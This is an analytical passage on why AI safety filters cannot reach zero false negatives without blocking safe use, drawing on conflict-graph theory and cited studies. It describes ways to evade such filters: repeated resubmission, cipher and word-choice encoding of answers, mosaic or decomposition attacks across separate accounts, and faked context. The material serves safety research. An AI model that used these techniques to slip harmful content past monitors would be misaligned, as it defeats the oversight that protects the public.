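Bhagoji and colleagues prove a more general constraint. Let q(s) be the probability that the filter handles a safe message s correctly when its sender submits the text with the worst chance of passing. Let q(u) be the probability that the filter catches an unsafe message u when its sender submits the text with the best chance of passing. If s and u share a text t, then q(s) is at most p(t) and q(u) is at most 1 − p(t), so

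q(s) + q(u) ≤ 1

To have zero false negatives, the filter must always block the unsafe input u, so q(u) = 1. It then never lets the safe input s through, so q(s) = 0. If the filter misses u 1% of the time, it can let s through at most 1% of the time.

Randomizing doesn't reduce the minimum total error either. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier does at least as well under attack. They obtain it by applying a threshold to the randomized classifier's probabilities. If a filter uses a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1 and passes only texts whose p(t) is above it, the chance that an unsafe message gets through is exactly the p(t) of its best text. The same reasoning applies to the worst text of a safe message. Averaged over all thresholds, the deterministic filters therefore have the same total error as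 the randomized one, so at least one of them must be as good or better.

In the worked example with its original conflicts, a filter that passes each shared text half the time has an expected error of 0.5 each on u1 and u2, 7.5 on s3 and 5 on s4, for a total of 13.5. This is the average of the totals for a filter that always blocks the shared texts (25) and one that always passes them (2).

Random choice can help a company that has only a few ready-made filters. Suppose an attacker can fool either of two filters, but not both with the same text. If the company picks one at random for each request, the attacker succeeds only half the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a small example in which the best single classifier of a restricted kind has an error of 1/3 under attack, while a random mixture of two has an error of 1/4. A company that can combine its filters can instead use a deterministic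 rule that blocks whatever either filter blocks. This attacker then never succeeds, but the company gets the false positives of both filters.

These results hold for a choice between passing and blocking. With three or more classes, randomizing can lower the total error, as *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) shows. Suppose that three equally common messages require three different responses, and that each pair shares a text but no text belongs to all three. A deterministic rule can be reliably right about only one message, so its error is 2/3. A rule that picks at random between the two possible responses to each shared text is right half the time about every message, so its error is 1/2. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) constructs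 further cases in which randomizing reduces the error significantly. A system that can pass a request, refuse it or refer the sender to a crisis line might benefit from randomizing. It still couldn't use randomness to guarantee zero errors on one kind of message while making fewer errors on messages that share a text with it, because the probabilities of being right about messages that share a text add up to at most 1 here too.

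### Repeated attempts

Randomness also gives an attacker a reason to submit the same text again. If a filter passes a harmful text 1% of the time and makes a fresh random choice at each attempt, the probability that at least one of 300 attempts gets through is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

The attacker has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts. To keep the risk over 300 attempts to 5%, the filter's chance of failure at each attempt would have to be about 0.017%. As the number of attempts grows without limit, the acceptable chance of failure per attempt approaches zero.

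The results on total error don't include this effect, because they measure the average error on a single attempt. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) argues that randomized defenses can be less secure than deterministic ones for this kind of reason. It recommends avoiding randomness where possible in defenses whose workings the attacker knows, and finds that deterministic defenses are easier to evaluate.

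A designer could have the filter make one random choice for each text and remember it, so resubmitting a text achieves nothing. The filter is then deterministic once it has made its choices. But if an attacker can change a comma and still get the same answer, the filter makes a new choice for the changed text. If an unsafe message can be written as 300 different texts, and the filter passes each with an independent probability of 1%, there is again a 95% chance that at least one passes.

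A safe sender who submits the same text as an attacker has the same chance of getting it through the randomized filter. Either would have a 95% chance of getting through at least once in 300 tries, but few people would ask an ordinary question 300 times. The filter therefore blocks most safe senders and lets in the most persistent attackers.

### Repeated observations

Judging a sender by a series of texts instead of a single one doesn't help if an unsafe sender can each time submit a text that a safe sender might also submit. Both senders could then produce the same series, and the filter would have to give them the same verdict. Longer codes fail for the same reason on a channel where any two symbols can be confused with each other.

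Statistical patterns that separate safe senders from unsafe ones may not hold against an attacker who knows about them. Suppose that safe senders use a certain polite wording in 90% of their texts and unsafe senders use it in 10%. If unsafe senders chose their wording independently in each text, the chance of one of them using it 20 times in a row would be 10^−20. A filter that trusted anyone with such a record would almost never produce a false negative on these senders. But an attacker who knows about the pattern can use the polite wording 20 times on purpose to gain the filter's trust.

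More observations do help if the attacker can't look like a safe user throughout. For example, a safe user might ask any one of ten questions but have no reason to ask all ten. A filter that reads one question at a time has to pass them all or block some safe users. A filter that reads the whole series can pass the individual questions and block the combination. This stops an attacker who needs all ten answers and can't spread the questions over several accounts.

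Zhang and colleagues describe a similar effect in communication. An adversary who may flip any of the bits reduces the capacity to zero. Suppose instead that at most a share w of the bits in a code word may be 1s, and that the adversary, who can't see the transmission, may flip at most a share p of the bits, where neither w nor p exceeds half. Communication at a positive rate is then possible exactly when w is greater than p, because the adversary can't flip enough bits to imitate a whole code word.

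Yi, Mudumbai and Xu (2020), in *Derivation of Information-Theoretically Optimal Adversarial Attacks with Applications to Robust Machine Learning*, also find that attacks are much harder when a classifier has several redundant copies of the input. Their attacker tries to reduce how much the input reveals about its label. Extra copies help the classifier if each one still carries some information about the label, but if the attacker can make every copy identical to one from the other class, the classifier has no information to combine.

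### Restricting the inputs

Shannon deals with confusable symbols by no longer using some of them. Similarly, the designer of an AI system can decide in advance which texts are legal and reject all others. If no legal text belongs to an unsafe message, the system has zero false negatives. The remaining safe messages and all the unsafe ones then form an independent set.

In an example by Vora and Kulkarni, a receiver gets more information by accepting fewer reports. A sender observes 0, 1 or 2 and reports a number. If it observes 0, it most wants the receiver to believe 1, then 0, then 2. If it observes 1, it is equally happy for the receiver to believe 1 or 2, and if it observes 2, it prefers the truth. A receiver who believes every report can only be sure of recovering 2, because the sender reports 0 as 1 and may report 1 as 2. If the receiver announces that it will treat any report of 1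 as an error, a sender who observes 0 has to choose between reporting 0 and 2, so it tells the truth and the receiver recovers both 0 and 2.

In this solution, a sender who observes 1 still reports 2. Vora and Kulkarni accept this error because they want to maximize the number of messages the receiver recovers. If 1 were unsafe and 2 safe, this error would be a false negative. A designer who wants zero false negatives must remove every report that an unsafe sender could use, even if this leaves fewer safe messages.

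Restricting the inputs doesn't by itself reduce the amount of safe use lost to reach zero false negatives. With the original conflicts in the worked example, the designer can keep s1, s2 and s5, which make up 75 of the 100 units of safe use. Once the conflict between u3 and s1 is discovered, only s2 and s5 remain, with 25 units. Publishing the rules in advance can help because safe senders then know how to word their requests. If s4 has a wording that unsafe senders can't use, the designer can allow that wording and tell people about it.

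The main advantage of a list of permitted texts is that the designer doesn't need to know every attack. A text missing from this list can only be a false positive, whereas one missing from a list of forbidden texts can be a false negative. The designer has to check only the permitted texts, and can add new ones after checking them.

Experts can check a short list, such as a menu of 200 questions, one entry at a time. A form with five drop-down menus of 20 options each allows 3.2 million texts, which is too many for people to read, so the designer needs an argument that covers all the combinations. The argument also has to cover series of requests, since a sender might combine the answers to several legal questions into something harmful. The designer can treat the entire session as a single text and restrict which sessions are legal. An attacker with two accounts could still combine two sessions,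 unless the designer has checked that no set of legal answers adds up to anything harmful.

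## What overlap and continuity imply for classifiers

A classifier can fail under attack because the two classes overlap, in which case no classifier could separate them. It can also fail because training produced a poor classifier for classes that a better one could separate. The separation condition concerns only overlap, so a record of failures doesn't show whether the condition holds. Finding out requires comparing the trained classifier with the best possible one.

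### Measuring overlap between images

Researchers first made this comparison for images. In 2021, Bhagoji and colleagues took 5,000 images from each of two classes in three standard collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs). They let an attacker move each image by up to a distance ε, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Two images from different classes therefore conflict when they are at most 2ε apart, because the attacker can turn both into the same image. If black is 0 and white is 1, an ε of 3 lets the attacker turn nine pixels of a digit from black to white, or change all 784 pixels by about 0.11 each.

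Let p(v) be the share of image v in the sample and q(v), as before, the probability of a correct verdict on v under the worst attack. The lowest possible error is

1 − max Σ p(v)q(v), where q(u) + q(v) ≤ 1 for every conflicting pair and each q is between 0 and 1

Everything in this problem is linear, so a computer can solve it by linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value under linear constraints. No classifier can go below the resulting value.

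Bhagoji and colleagues found that the minimum loss stayed at zero up to an attack budget of about 3 for MNIST and 4 for CIFAR-10. Trained networks did worse than the minimum, and how much worse depended on the measure. On Fashion-MNIST with a budget of 5, the lowest possible cross-entropy (a loss that also penalizes unsure answers) was 0.401, and a network trained on attacked images reached 0.451, so most of its loss was unavoidable. The gap between the network's error rate and the lowest possible error rate was far larger.

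In 2023, Dai and colleagues extended the method to more than two classes, where three or more images can all conflict at once. They trained a network on 1,000 images each of airplanes, birds and ships from CIFAR-10. At an attack budget where the lowest possible error was close to zero, the network's error was still about 0.6, barely better than the 0.67 expected from random guessing. They also looked up the best "certified" models, which have a proof that no attack within the budget can change particular answers.

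| Images | Attacker's budget | Error of the best certified model | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 0.27 | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0 |

Certified error counts every image for which the proof fails, so real attacks might succeed less often. Even so, these classifiers were brittle on images that a perfect classifier could have told apart. Larger networks helped only a little, and Dai and colleagues could not say whether the networks couldn't represent a better classifier or training failed to find one. Brittleness alone therefore doesn't prove that two classes are inseparable.

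A minimum of zero doesn't prove that the classes are separable either. It applies only to the sampled images, and a classifier could reach it by comparing each input with a stored copy of the sample, then do badly on new images. Bhagoji and colleagues showed this problem with artificial data in 100 dimensions, drawn from two overlapping bell curves. Any classifier must make errors on these curves, but at small budgets the samples contained no conflicts. The minimum rose as the researchers added samples. A sample without conflicts may therefore just be too small, though any conflict found in a sample is real.

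More recent theory, such as *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026), separates the unavoidable error caused by an attack from the error a classifier adds by falling short of the best possible one.

### Why text is harder to measure

No published work appears to have computed a conflict graph for text. Distance between images is a reasonable stand-in for difference in meaning, because a picture of a cat still shows a cat after a small change to its pixels. The number of words changed is a less reliable measure for text, because deleting the word "not" can reverse an instruction, while a translation can change every word and keep the meaning.

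In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by measuring distance inside the classifier. They trained three classifiers to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each converts a text into a list of numbers, x, and computes a score from the weighted sum w·x + b. The team drew boxes around the lists for 10,000 known toxic texts and checked whether every point in a box scored above the threshold. Because the score rises with the weighted sum, the lowest score in a box is at the corner that has the low end of the range for each number with a positive weight and the high end for each number with a negative weight.

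Every box contained points that the classifier would pass. Such a point may not correspond to any text, and the researchers had no way to convert points into text. But some of the 10,000 toxic texts scored between 0.002 and 0.070, far below the thresholds, so the classifiers did have false negatives.

A separate test by Kezins and colleagues helps to show where such errors come from. They lowered each classifier's threshold until it caught all of 100 toxic texts, and then measured its performance on 100 harmless ones. From the precision they report, the BERT classifier blocked 59 of the harmless texts, the GPT-2 classifier 83 and the Llama classifier only 3. The texts were the same each time, and the classifiers had trained on a different collection, so the Llama classifier had not simply memorized them. At most 3 of the 100 harmless texts can be inseparable from the toxic ones in this test.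 The other false positives came from the weaker models or their training. (Nobody was rewording the toxic texts to get them through, which could have created more conflicts.)

How much harmful and harmless texts overlap inside a model also varies between models. *DeepSight* (2026), which describes a toolkit for testing language models, reports that Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct represents safe and harmful texts very similarly. It attributes this to training and recommends retraining, because moving a threshold can't separate texts that the model represents alike. Overlap also depends on which harmless texts are compared. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) finds that harmful prompts are easy to distinguish from routine chat inside Llama-3.1-8B, but overlap substantially with harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, such as drug use in a story.

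### Errors that better training cannot remove

Some overlap arises because the filter lacks information. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examines 41,944 pairs of prompts and responses from seven models. Only 8.5% of the prompts drew a harmful response from any model, and only 3.5% of those drew one from all seven. If the policy is to block harmful responses, a filter that reads only the prompt and has no information about which model will answer can't always be right, because the same prompt may lead to a harmful answer from one model and a refusal from another.

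The study scored filters by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Trained filters scored between 0.05 and 0.51 when they read only the prompt, and up to 0.885 when they also read the response. So the response resolved conflicts that no amount of training on prompts alone could have. Filters trained on full responses reached about 85–95% of their final score after reading only the first third of the response.

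Disagreement among the people who label the texts also sets a minimum error. If three of five people label a post offensive, a classifier that labels it offensive will disagree with a randomly chosen labeler 40% of the time, and one that labels it not offensive will disagree 60%. In general, the minimum error on a text is 1 minus the share of people who chose the most common label.

*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) estimates this minimum for about 10,750 texts, each labeled offensive or not by five people. A public classifier had an error of 0.332. By a conservative estimate, 0.137 of that was unavoidable because of ambiguity, while other estimators give about 0.21. The estimates differ because five labels per text are too few to separate real disagreement from careless labeling.

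In one collection of social media posts, much of the disagreement between labelers appears to be real. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts that labelers disagreed on, where the choice was between hateful and merely offensive. The labelers also highlighted the words that justified their choice. In 58% of the pairs who disagreed, the two people had more than half of their highlighted words in common, which suggests that they noticed much the same words but drew the line between hateful and offensive in different places.

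A written policy that specifies which posts count as hateful removes this kind of overlap, even though many people would draw the line elsewhere.

### The defense trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, argue for a limit that would hold even without any overlap. They consider a defense that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. In their model, X is the space of all prompts, f(x) is a score for how badly the model behaves on prompt x, and a prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. The defense is a function D that turns each prompt into another prompt. They prove that D can't have all three of these properties:

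- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It is complete, meaning that f(D(x)) is below τ for every prompt x.

The proof assumes that f is continuous, that some prompts are safe and others score above τ, and that X is connected, meaning that it can't be divided into two separate open parts. (It also needs a technical condition that distinct points have separate neighborhoods.) It has five steps:

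1. The defense leaves safe prompts unchanged, so each of them is a fixed point, with D(x) = x.
2. The fixed points form a closed set, which contains all of its own limits. If a series of unchanged prompts approaches some prompt z, continuity means that D(z) = z as well.
3. The safe region is open, because a small enough change to a safe prompt keeps its score below τ.
4. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region is neither of these, so it isn't closed, and there is a prompt z just outside it that safe prompts approach.
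5. The score of z can't be above τ, because it is a limit of scores below τ, and it can't be below τ, because z isn't safe. So f(z) = τ, and by step 2 the defense leaves z unchanged.

A computer has checked the proof, so any objection has to be to its premises or to what its conclusion means.

The theorem does not rule out a defense with no harmful outputs if real harm begins above the threshold τ. Suppose that prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, that f(x) = x, and that τ is 0.5. The defense D(x) = min(x, 0.5) is continuous, leaves safe prompts unchanged and never produces anything above 0.5. Its only failure is that some outputs score exactly 0.5. If real harm begins at 0.51, none of its outputs are harmful, and the only prompts it changes unnecessarily are those between 0.5 and 0.51. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem poses no problem when behavior at the threshold is benign.

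To show that some outputs stay above the threshold, they need a further assumption about steepness. Let K be the most by which the defense can stretch the distance between two prompts. Because z stays in place, the defense can move a prompt x by at most K + 1 times its distance from z. Let ℓ be the largest change in score that the defense achieves per unit of movement. Then x remains unsafe if

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · distance(x, z)

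This condition depends on both the defense and the model. A defense that moves prompts in the direction that lowers the score fastest has a large ℓ, so there may be no prompts that meet the condition. In the example above, ℓ and K are both 1, so no prompt meets it.

Bhatt and colleagues tested this result on GPT-3.5 Turbo, using a grid of prompts arranged by how indirect they were and how much they appealed to authority. The grid had 82 filled cells. They first built a smooth defense that moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction of greatest improvement. The theorem predicted that 3 cells would remain unsafe, and 68 did, including those 3. They also tried discontinuous defenses, which jump from one cell to another. When these could move a prompt by only one cell, 55 cells remained unsafe, but with jumps of up to eight cells, none did.

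### Text is discrete, and filters may refuse

The trilemma's premises don't fit text filters. Written prompts are discrete strings, so every set of prompts is both open and closed, and step 4 fails. Every function on this space is also continuous, so a defense can leave all safe prompts unchanged, replace every unsafe one with "Hello" and satisfy all three properties. Bhatt and colleagues give a two-point version of this counterexample themselves.

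One reply to the objection that text is discrete is to extend any finite set of observed scores to a continuous function on a connected space, where the theorem applies. But the point z at which the defense then fails may not correspond to any string, so nobody could type it as a prompt.

Their other reply is a separate theorem for finite sets. If a defense leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every output safe, it must turn two different prompts into the same one, because it turns any unsafe prompt u into some safe prompt s and also leaves s as s. This is true, but losing the difference between u and s is not a safety failure, since the model answers only the safe prompt s. Anyone who wants to detect attacks can still examine the original prompt. A filter that blocks more than one text also gives different senders the same refusal.

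The theorem also does not cover filters that pass or block each text. Bhatt and colleagues' introduction gives classifiers that flag suspicious prompts as an example of the defenses they have in mind, but their stated scope excludes blocklists, discrete classifiers, output filters and systems whose classifiers may reject a prompt.

Continuity does matter inside a filter, since neural networks typically convert text into points in a continuous space and compute a continuous score there. But a continuous score can still lead to perfect verdicts. If S and U are the points for a finite set of safe and unsafe texts, and no point belongs to both, the score

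g(x) = d(x, S) / (d(x, S) + d(x, U))

is continuous, where d is the distance to the nearest point in the set. It equals 0 on every safe text and 1 on every unsafe one, so a threshold of 0.5 separates them perfectly. The score has to cross 0.5 somewhere between a safe point and an unsafe one, but there need not be a text at the crossing. Continuity does limit how gradually the score can change. If a safe and an unsafe text are 0.01 apart and the designer wants their scores to differ by at least 0.5, the score must change by at least 50 per unit of distance between them.

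### Gates for systems that modify themselves

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (Scrivens, 2026) starts from overlap instead of continuity. It considers an AI system that repeatedly proposes changes to its own parameters, and a gate that accepts or rejects each one. An unsafe change that the gate accepts corresponds to a filter's false negative. A classifier gate measures a few features of each proposed change and uses them to accept or reject it.

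Scrivens proves that, under an overlap assumption, a classifier with zero probability of accepting an unsafe change also has zero probability of accepting a safe one. The assumption is that any set of feature values with zero probability for unsafe changes also has zero probability for safe ones. If the classifier has zero risk, the set of feature values it accepts has zero probability for unsafe changes, and therefore for safe ones too.

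This assumption, called absolute continuity, is much stronger than ordinary overlap. Scrivens's result requires that unsafe changes can occur practically everywhere that safe ones do. Suppose instead that a feature is spread evenly between 0 and 2 for safe changes, and between 1 and 3 for unsafe ones. The classes overlap between 1 and 2, but a gate that accepts only values below 1 has zero risk and accepts half the safe changes. Two bell curves do meet the requirement, because neither ever falls to exactly zero.

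For bell curves, Scrivens also calculates what a classifier can achieve if it has a small nonzero risk. The table applies to the best possible classifier when the two curves' averages are one standard deviation apart.

| Unsafe changes accepted | Safe changes accepted |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.33% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.055% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0087% |

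At the lowest risk in the table, a classifier would accept about 87 of a million safe changes. These figures depend heavily on the distance between the averages. If that distance were five standard deviations, then by the same formula a classifier could accept about 60% of safe changes at a risk of one in a million.

Scrivens contrasts classifiers with a verifier, which accepts a change only if it can prove that the change is safe. The verifier starts from parameters known to be safe by a margin m. If moving the parameters by one unit can reduce the margin by at most L, any change smaller than m/L is safe. The verifier accepts every change within that distance and rejects all others, so its false-negative rate is zero and it still accepts some changes.

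In a test on the language model GPT-2, Scrivens allowed changes to 147,456 parameters. A change counted as safe if the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6, twice its starting value of 16.3. Scrivens estimated L at 0.168, including a fivefold safety factor. That would give a radius of about 97, but Scrivens capped it at 2.53, half the length of the starting parameter vector. All 50 random changes tested inside this radius were safe, as were 92 of 100 outside it. Scrivens reports that the verifier accepts 35.2% of safe changes.

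The zero false-negative rate in this test is conditional because Scrivens estimated L from random probes rather than proving it. Fifty clean results alone would be consistent with a failure rate of about 6%. Inside the radius, perplexity never rose by more than about 0.05, so none of the tested changes came close to the safety limit. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens reports a proven value of L and therefore an unconditional zero false-negative rate.

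Scrivens contrasts classifying with verifying, but the two gates also take different inputs. The overlap assumption applies to the classifier's few features, whereas the verifier checks the parameters themselves. The assumption must be false for the parameters, because safe changes can fall inside the verified region and unsafe ones can't. A classifier that took the parameters as input could learn to accept the same region and would then have the same zero risk. With a proof, the designer knows where such a region is, which training alone can't guarantee.

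Scrivens argues that overlap is unavoidable, partly because no gate would be needed if safe and unsafe changes were perfectly separable. But someone would still have to apply the rule that separates them, and that rule would be a gate. A companion study measured separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 standard deviations in three systems, but as with the BERT and GPT-2 classifiers above, these small separations may reflect poor features more than inseparable classes.

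According to Scrivens, the results may not apply to cases such as discrete parameter spaces and perfectly separable classes. Text is discrete, so the results apply to a text filter only if unsafe texts can have practically every combination of features that safe texts have.

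## Texts that are safe from one sender and unsafe from another

Better text features can't help a filter distinguish between two senders who submit exactly the same words. For example, a hospital's security team and a criminal gang may both ask a model to find flaws in the hospital's software. The answer would help either of them, but the request is harmful only when it comes from the gang.

### Dual use

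Knowledge is "dual-use" when it has both harmless and harmful applications. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Some safety systems try to infer the sender's purpose from the chat, but Wybitul points out that an attacker can easily fabricate everything in it. Adding a sentence such as "I work in a hospital" does not prove who the sender is, because anyone can type it.

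*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, from July 2026, frames this problem as a trilemma in which useful capability, reliable safety and open access can't all coexist. In its setting, a safeguard has to decide before anyone can see how the sender will use the answer. The same answer can help a professional or an attacker, and the attacker can imitate a harmless request and the chat history before it. The paper derives a lower bound on the worst-case help that attackers will get from a safeguard that keeps giving useful answers.

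A short argument shows why there must be such a minimum. Let e be all the evidence the filter sees, including any stated purpose and chat history, and let a(e) be the probability that the filter lets the sender have the answer. If professionals present evidence e with frequency q(e), the share of their requests that succeed is

U = Σ q(e)a(e)

An attacker who copies the evidence of a randomly chosen professional also succeeds with probability U. An attacker who copies the most effective evidence does at least as well, because the largest a(e) can't be below the average. A filter that answers 90% of professionals' requests therefore gives an attacker at least a 90% chance of success on the first attempt, and a filter with zero false negatives can't answer any professional's request.

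The most questionable premise is that both senders need the same answer. A parent who asks about cleaning products needs to know which ones to keep apart, but not the quantities that would do the most damage. A model that leaves out the quantities still serves the parent and helps a poisoner less. The minimum applies only to the part of the answer that both senders need. That part is large for software flaws, because defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw before they can fix or exploit it.

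Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, so their users lose some useful capabilities. Anthropic offers models with fewer blocks, but only to security professionals who pass its vetting.

### Answers in code

A model's answer can also look harmless to the filter and mean something else to the user, if the user has told the model to write in code. Glukhov and colleagues use this possibility to argue that an output filter must permit either everything or nothing. Their theorem concerns a set P of permissible texts up to some fixed length, and it makes three assumptions:

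- If a text x is impermissible, so is any reversible transformation g(x), provided the user knows how to undo g.
- The model can apply any transformation that the user describes to its own answer.
- The user may know any transformation at all, and the filter can't tell which.

For the proof, suppose that P contains some texts but not others. Pick a permissible text a and an impermissible text b, and let g swap the two and leave every other text alone. If the model outputs a, this might be g(b), intended for a user who will turn it back into b. By the first assumption, a is then impermissible, which contradicts the choice of a. So P contains either every text or none. (Glukhov and colleagues match up larger sets of texts, but one of each is enough.)

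The proof counts a text as impermissible if the user might be able to decode it into something harmful, as zero false negatives requires. In graph terms, a message is the content the user ends up with, and its texts are all the outputs from which some user could recover it. If any transformation is allowed, every output can carry every message, so every pair of messages shares a text and is confusable. This corresponds to Shannon's channels with zero capacity, and a filter with zero false negatives has to block everything.

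However, the swap in this proof doesn't help an attacker. A user who receives a can recover b only if they already have b, so the model has given them nothing new. In general, a transformation fitted to one known text contains that text's harmful content. A useful transformation has to work for answers the user doesn't know yet, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers would rely on that kind.

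Codes with short keys make far fewer pairs of texts confusable. A cipher with a 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^38 possible keys, so a given harmful text has at most that many encrypted forms. If a writer has 100 sensible choices for each token, about 10^200 of the 10^470 possible strings of 100 tokens are readable. If the cipher's output resembles random strings, the chance that at least one key turns a given harmful text into a readable one is less than 10^−231. The encrypted answer will look like gibberish, which the filter can refuse.

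This refusal also blocks harmless requests for compressed data, file checksums, random passwords or text in a language the filter can't read. But a filter that allows such text can miss harmful content hidden in it. *Position*, a later version of the paper (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), gives an example in which GPT-4 Turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models didn't recognize them as harmful.

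Refusing gibberish doesn't stop codes hidden in readable text. If a model can choose between two equally natural words at each step, each choice can carry one bit. Singling out one of 10^200 readable 100-token texts takes about 664 bits, so about 660 words of innocent prose could carry a harmful answer of that length. Glukhov and colleagues describe an extreme version in which the filter permits only two outputs. The user assigns 0 to one and 1 to the other, then asks for the answer one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a 1,000-character answer would take 8,000 requests.

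This attack works even if the user doesn't know the answer in advance, so it supports the conclusion better than the original proof does. If the model follows such instructions perfectly and nothing checks the instructions, an output filter can safely permit only one output. A refusal message also counts as an output, so a filter that permits one answer and otherwise refuses gives the attacker two signals.

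The attack depends on the user's instructions reaching the model. The 2024 version acknowledges that the theorem doesn't cover input filters or filters that read the prompt and answer together. A filter that has the code can reverse it and judge the content. Attackers can respond by disguising the instructions, for example as a program whose behavior is hard to predict or as a message that takes too much computing time to decrypt.

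### Harmful wholes from permitted parts

Attackers can also avoid harmful texts altogether by requesting harmless pieces and assembling them, which Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt.

Any text can be broken down into letters, which every useful model must be able to produce. But a user who asks for the letters of a harmful text one by one must already know the text. Asking for a harmful text in parts is a real threat only when the attacker knows how the parts fit together but lacks some of them.

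In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works on 491 harmful programming tasks that two commercial models refused outright. For 262 of them, a weaker model without safeguards could not do the task alone, but it split the task into parts, got a protected service to answer each part separately, and combined the answers into a program that passed all its tests.

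Harm may appear only when the answers to three or more requests are combined, which a graph with lines between pairs of requests can't represent. Sun and colleagues therefore use a hypergraph, in which one line can join any number of points. Each line joins a minimal set of requests whose answers together complete a harmful task. A filter has to block at least one request on every line to be safe no matter who combines the answers.

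Suppose four harmless requests A, B, C and D account for 10, 20, 40 and 5 units of safe use. A, B and C together complete one harmful task, and C and D complete another. Blocking C alone would prevent both tasks but lose 40 units. Blocking A and D would also prevent both and lose only 15, the smallest possible loss. A filter that judges one text at a time can therefore have zero false negatives even against combinations, but only if it withholds some of the parts from everybody.

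A filter that stores earlier requests can release A and B and then withhold C, but only if it can link all three requests to one person. Three accounts with no visible connection may belong to three ordinary users or to one attacker who combines the answers elsewhere, and the filter has the same request history in both cases.

Sun and colleagues calculate the cost for a filter that knows exactly which part each request supplies. They assume that the attacker makes one attempt at each part, and that nothing distinguishes the attacker's requests from harmless ones for the same parts. Let D be the number of harmless requests for the part that is cheapest to block, and let B be the average number of harmless requests that the filter blocks. For a single task, the attacker's lowest possible chance of success is

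1 − B/D

or zero if B is at least D. With four harmless requests for that part, the filter can stop the attack for certain only by blocking all four. If it blocks them all a quarter of the time, which averages one blocked request, the attack still succeeds 75% of the time.

Sun and colleagues tested defenses on held-out tasks, allowing them to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same parts and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. The best realistic defense within these limits let 97.6% of attacks succeed on the first attempt. A filter with perfect knowledge of the parts and one shared record for all users could stop every attack, but it blocked 22% of the harmless requests for those parts. The tasks and traffic were synthetic, so these percentages may not hold for a real service.

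### Incomplete definitions of harm

Even a filter that knew every sender's identity and plans would need a definition of harm. In *What is Harm?*, Young (2025) argues that nobody can specify harm completely. Let O be the true classification of cases as harmful or harmless, and I the information in the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain the true classification is, and the mutual information I(O;I) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that

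I(O;I) < H(O)

Mutual information can never exceed entropy, so the theorem's only new claim is that the two can't be equal. In a two-step proof sketch, Young argues that harm contains information the specification lacks because harm is external to it, and that a perfect specification would lack nothing. The first step assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove. Whether a number is even is also external to any computer program, yet a program that checks the last digit captures it completely.

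Young's example from medicine supports the more modest claim that some cases may have no single true classification. A system told to "minimize harm" has to choose between treating five patients with moderate injuries and treating one with a severe injury. Even perfect predictions of the outcomes wouldn't settle the choice, because people disagree about how to compare the two harms.

A gap in the specification doesn't by itself rule out zero false negatives. Young proposes the ratio I(O;I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, where higher is better. Suppose half of all texts are harmful, and a filter blocks all of them along with half of the harmless ones. This filter has no false negatives, but the ratio computed from its verdicts is only about 0.31. A filter that passes all the harmless texts and half of the harmful ones has the same ratio. A filter that gets every text wrong has a ratio of 1,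 because you can still infer the true classification from its verdicts.

When people disagree about what is harmful, a cautious designer can block every text that any of them considers harmful. If three reviewers each object to 10% of texts, this policy blocks between 10% and 30%, depending on how much their objections overlap. It has zero false negatives by all three standards. It can still miss harms that none of the reviewers foresaw, and Young notes that harm often becomes clear only afterward.

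### What can tell the senders apart

A stated purpose is the easiest kind of added information to provide and to fake. It may expose a careless attacker, but it can't remove a line from the conflict graph, because an attacker can state the same purpose a professional would.

Account history is harder to copy if harmless users keep returning to the same accounts. Sun and colleagues studied a case in which harmless requests came from established accounts that the filter could recognize, and attacks came from new ones. They found that a filter with perfect knowledge of the parts could stop every one-attempt attack while blocking only 0.8% of the harmless requests for those parts. When everybody used new accounts, it had to block 17.5% of them.

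Retries also weaken this defense. With the filter limited to blocking 1% of harmless requests, the attacker's chance of success in the favorable case rose from zero to 37% with two attempts and to 92% with sixteen. Harmless users retry too, so repeated blocks of the same people use up the 1% limit. In a separate simulation, an attacker who learned only from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who never changed approach.

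An attacker can get around checks on account history by opening new accounts or by building up an innocent record first. The service can make this harder by charging for accounts or checking identities, but legitimate newcomers then face the same fees or checks. Storing everyone's history also takes away some of users' privacy.

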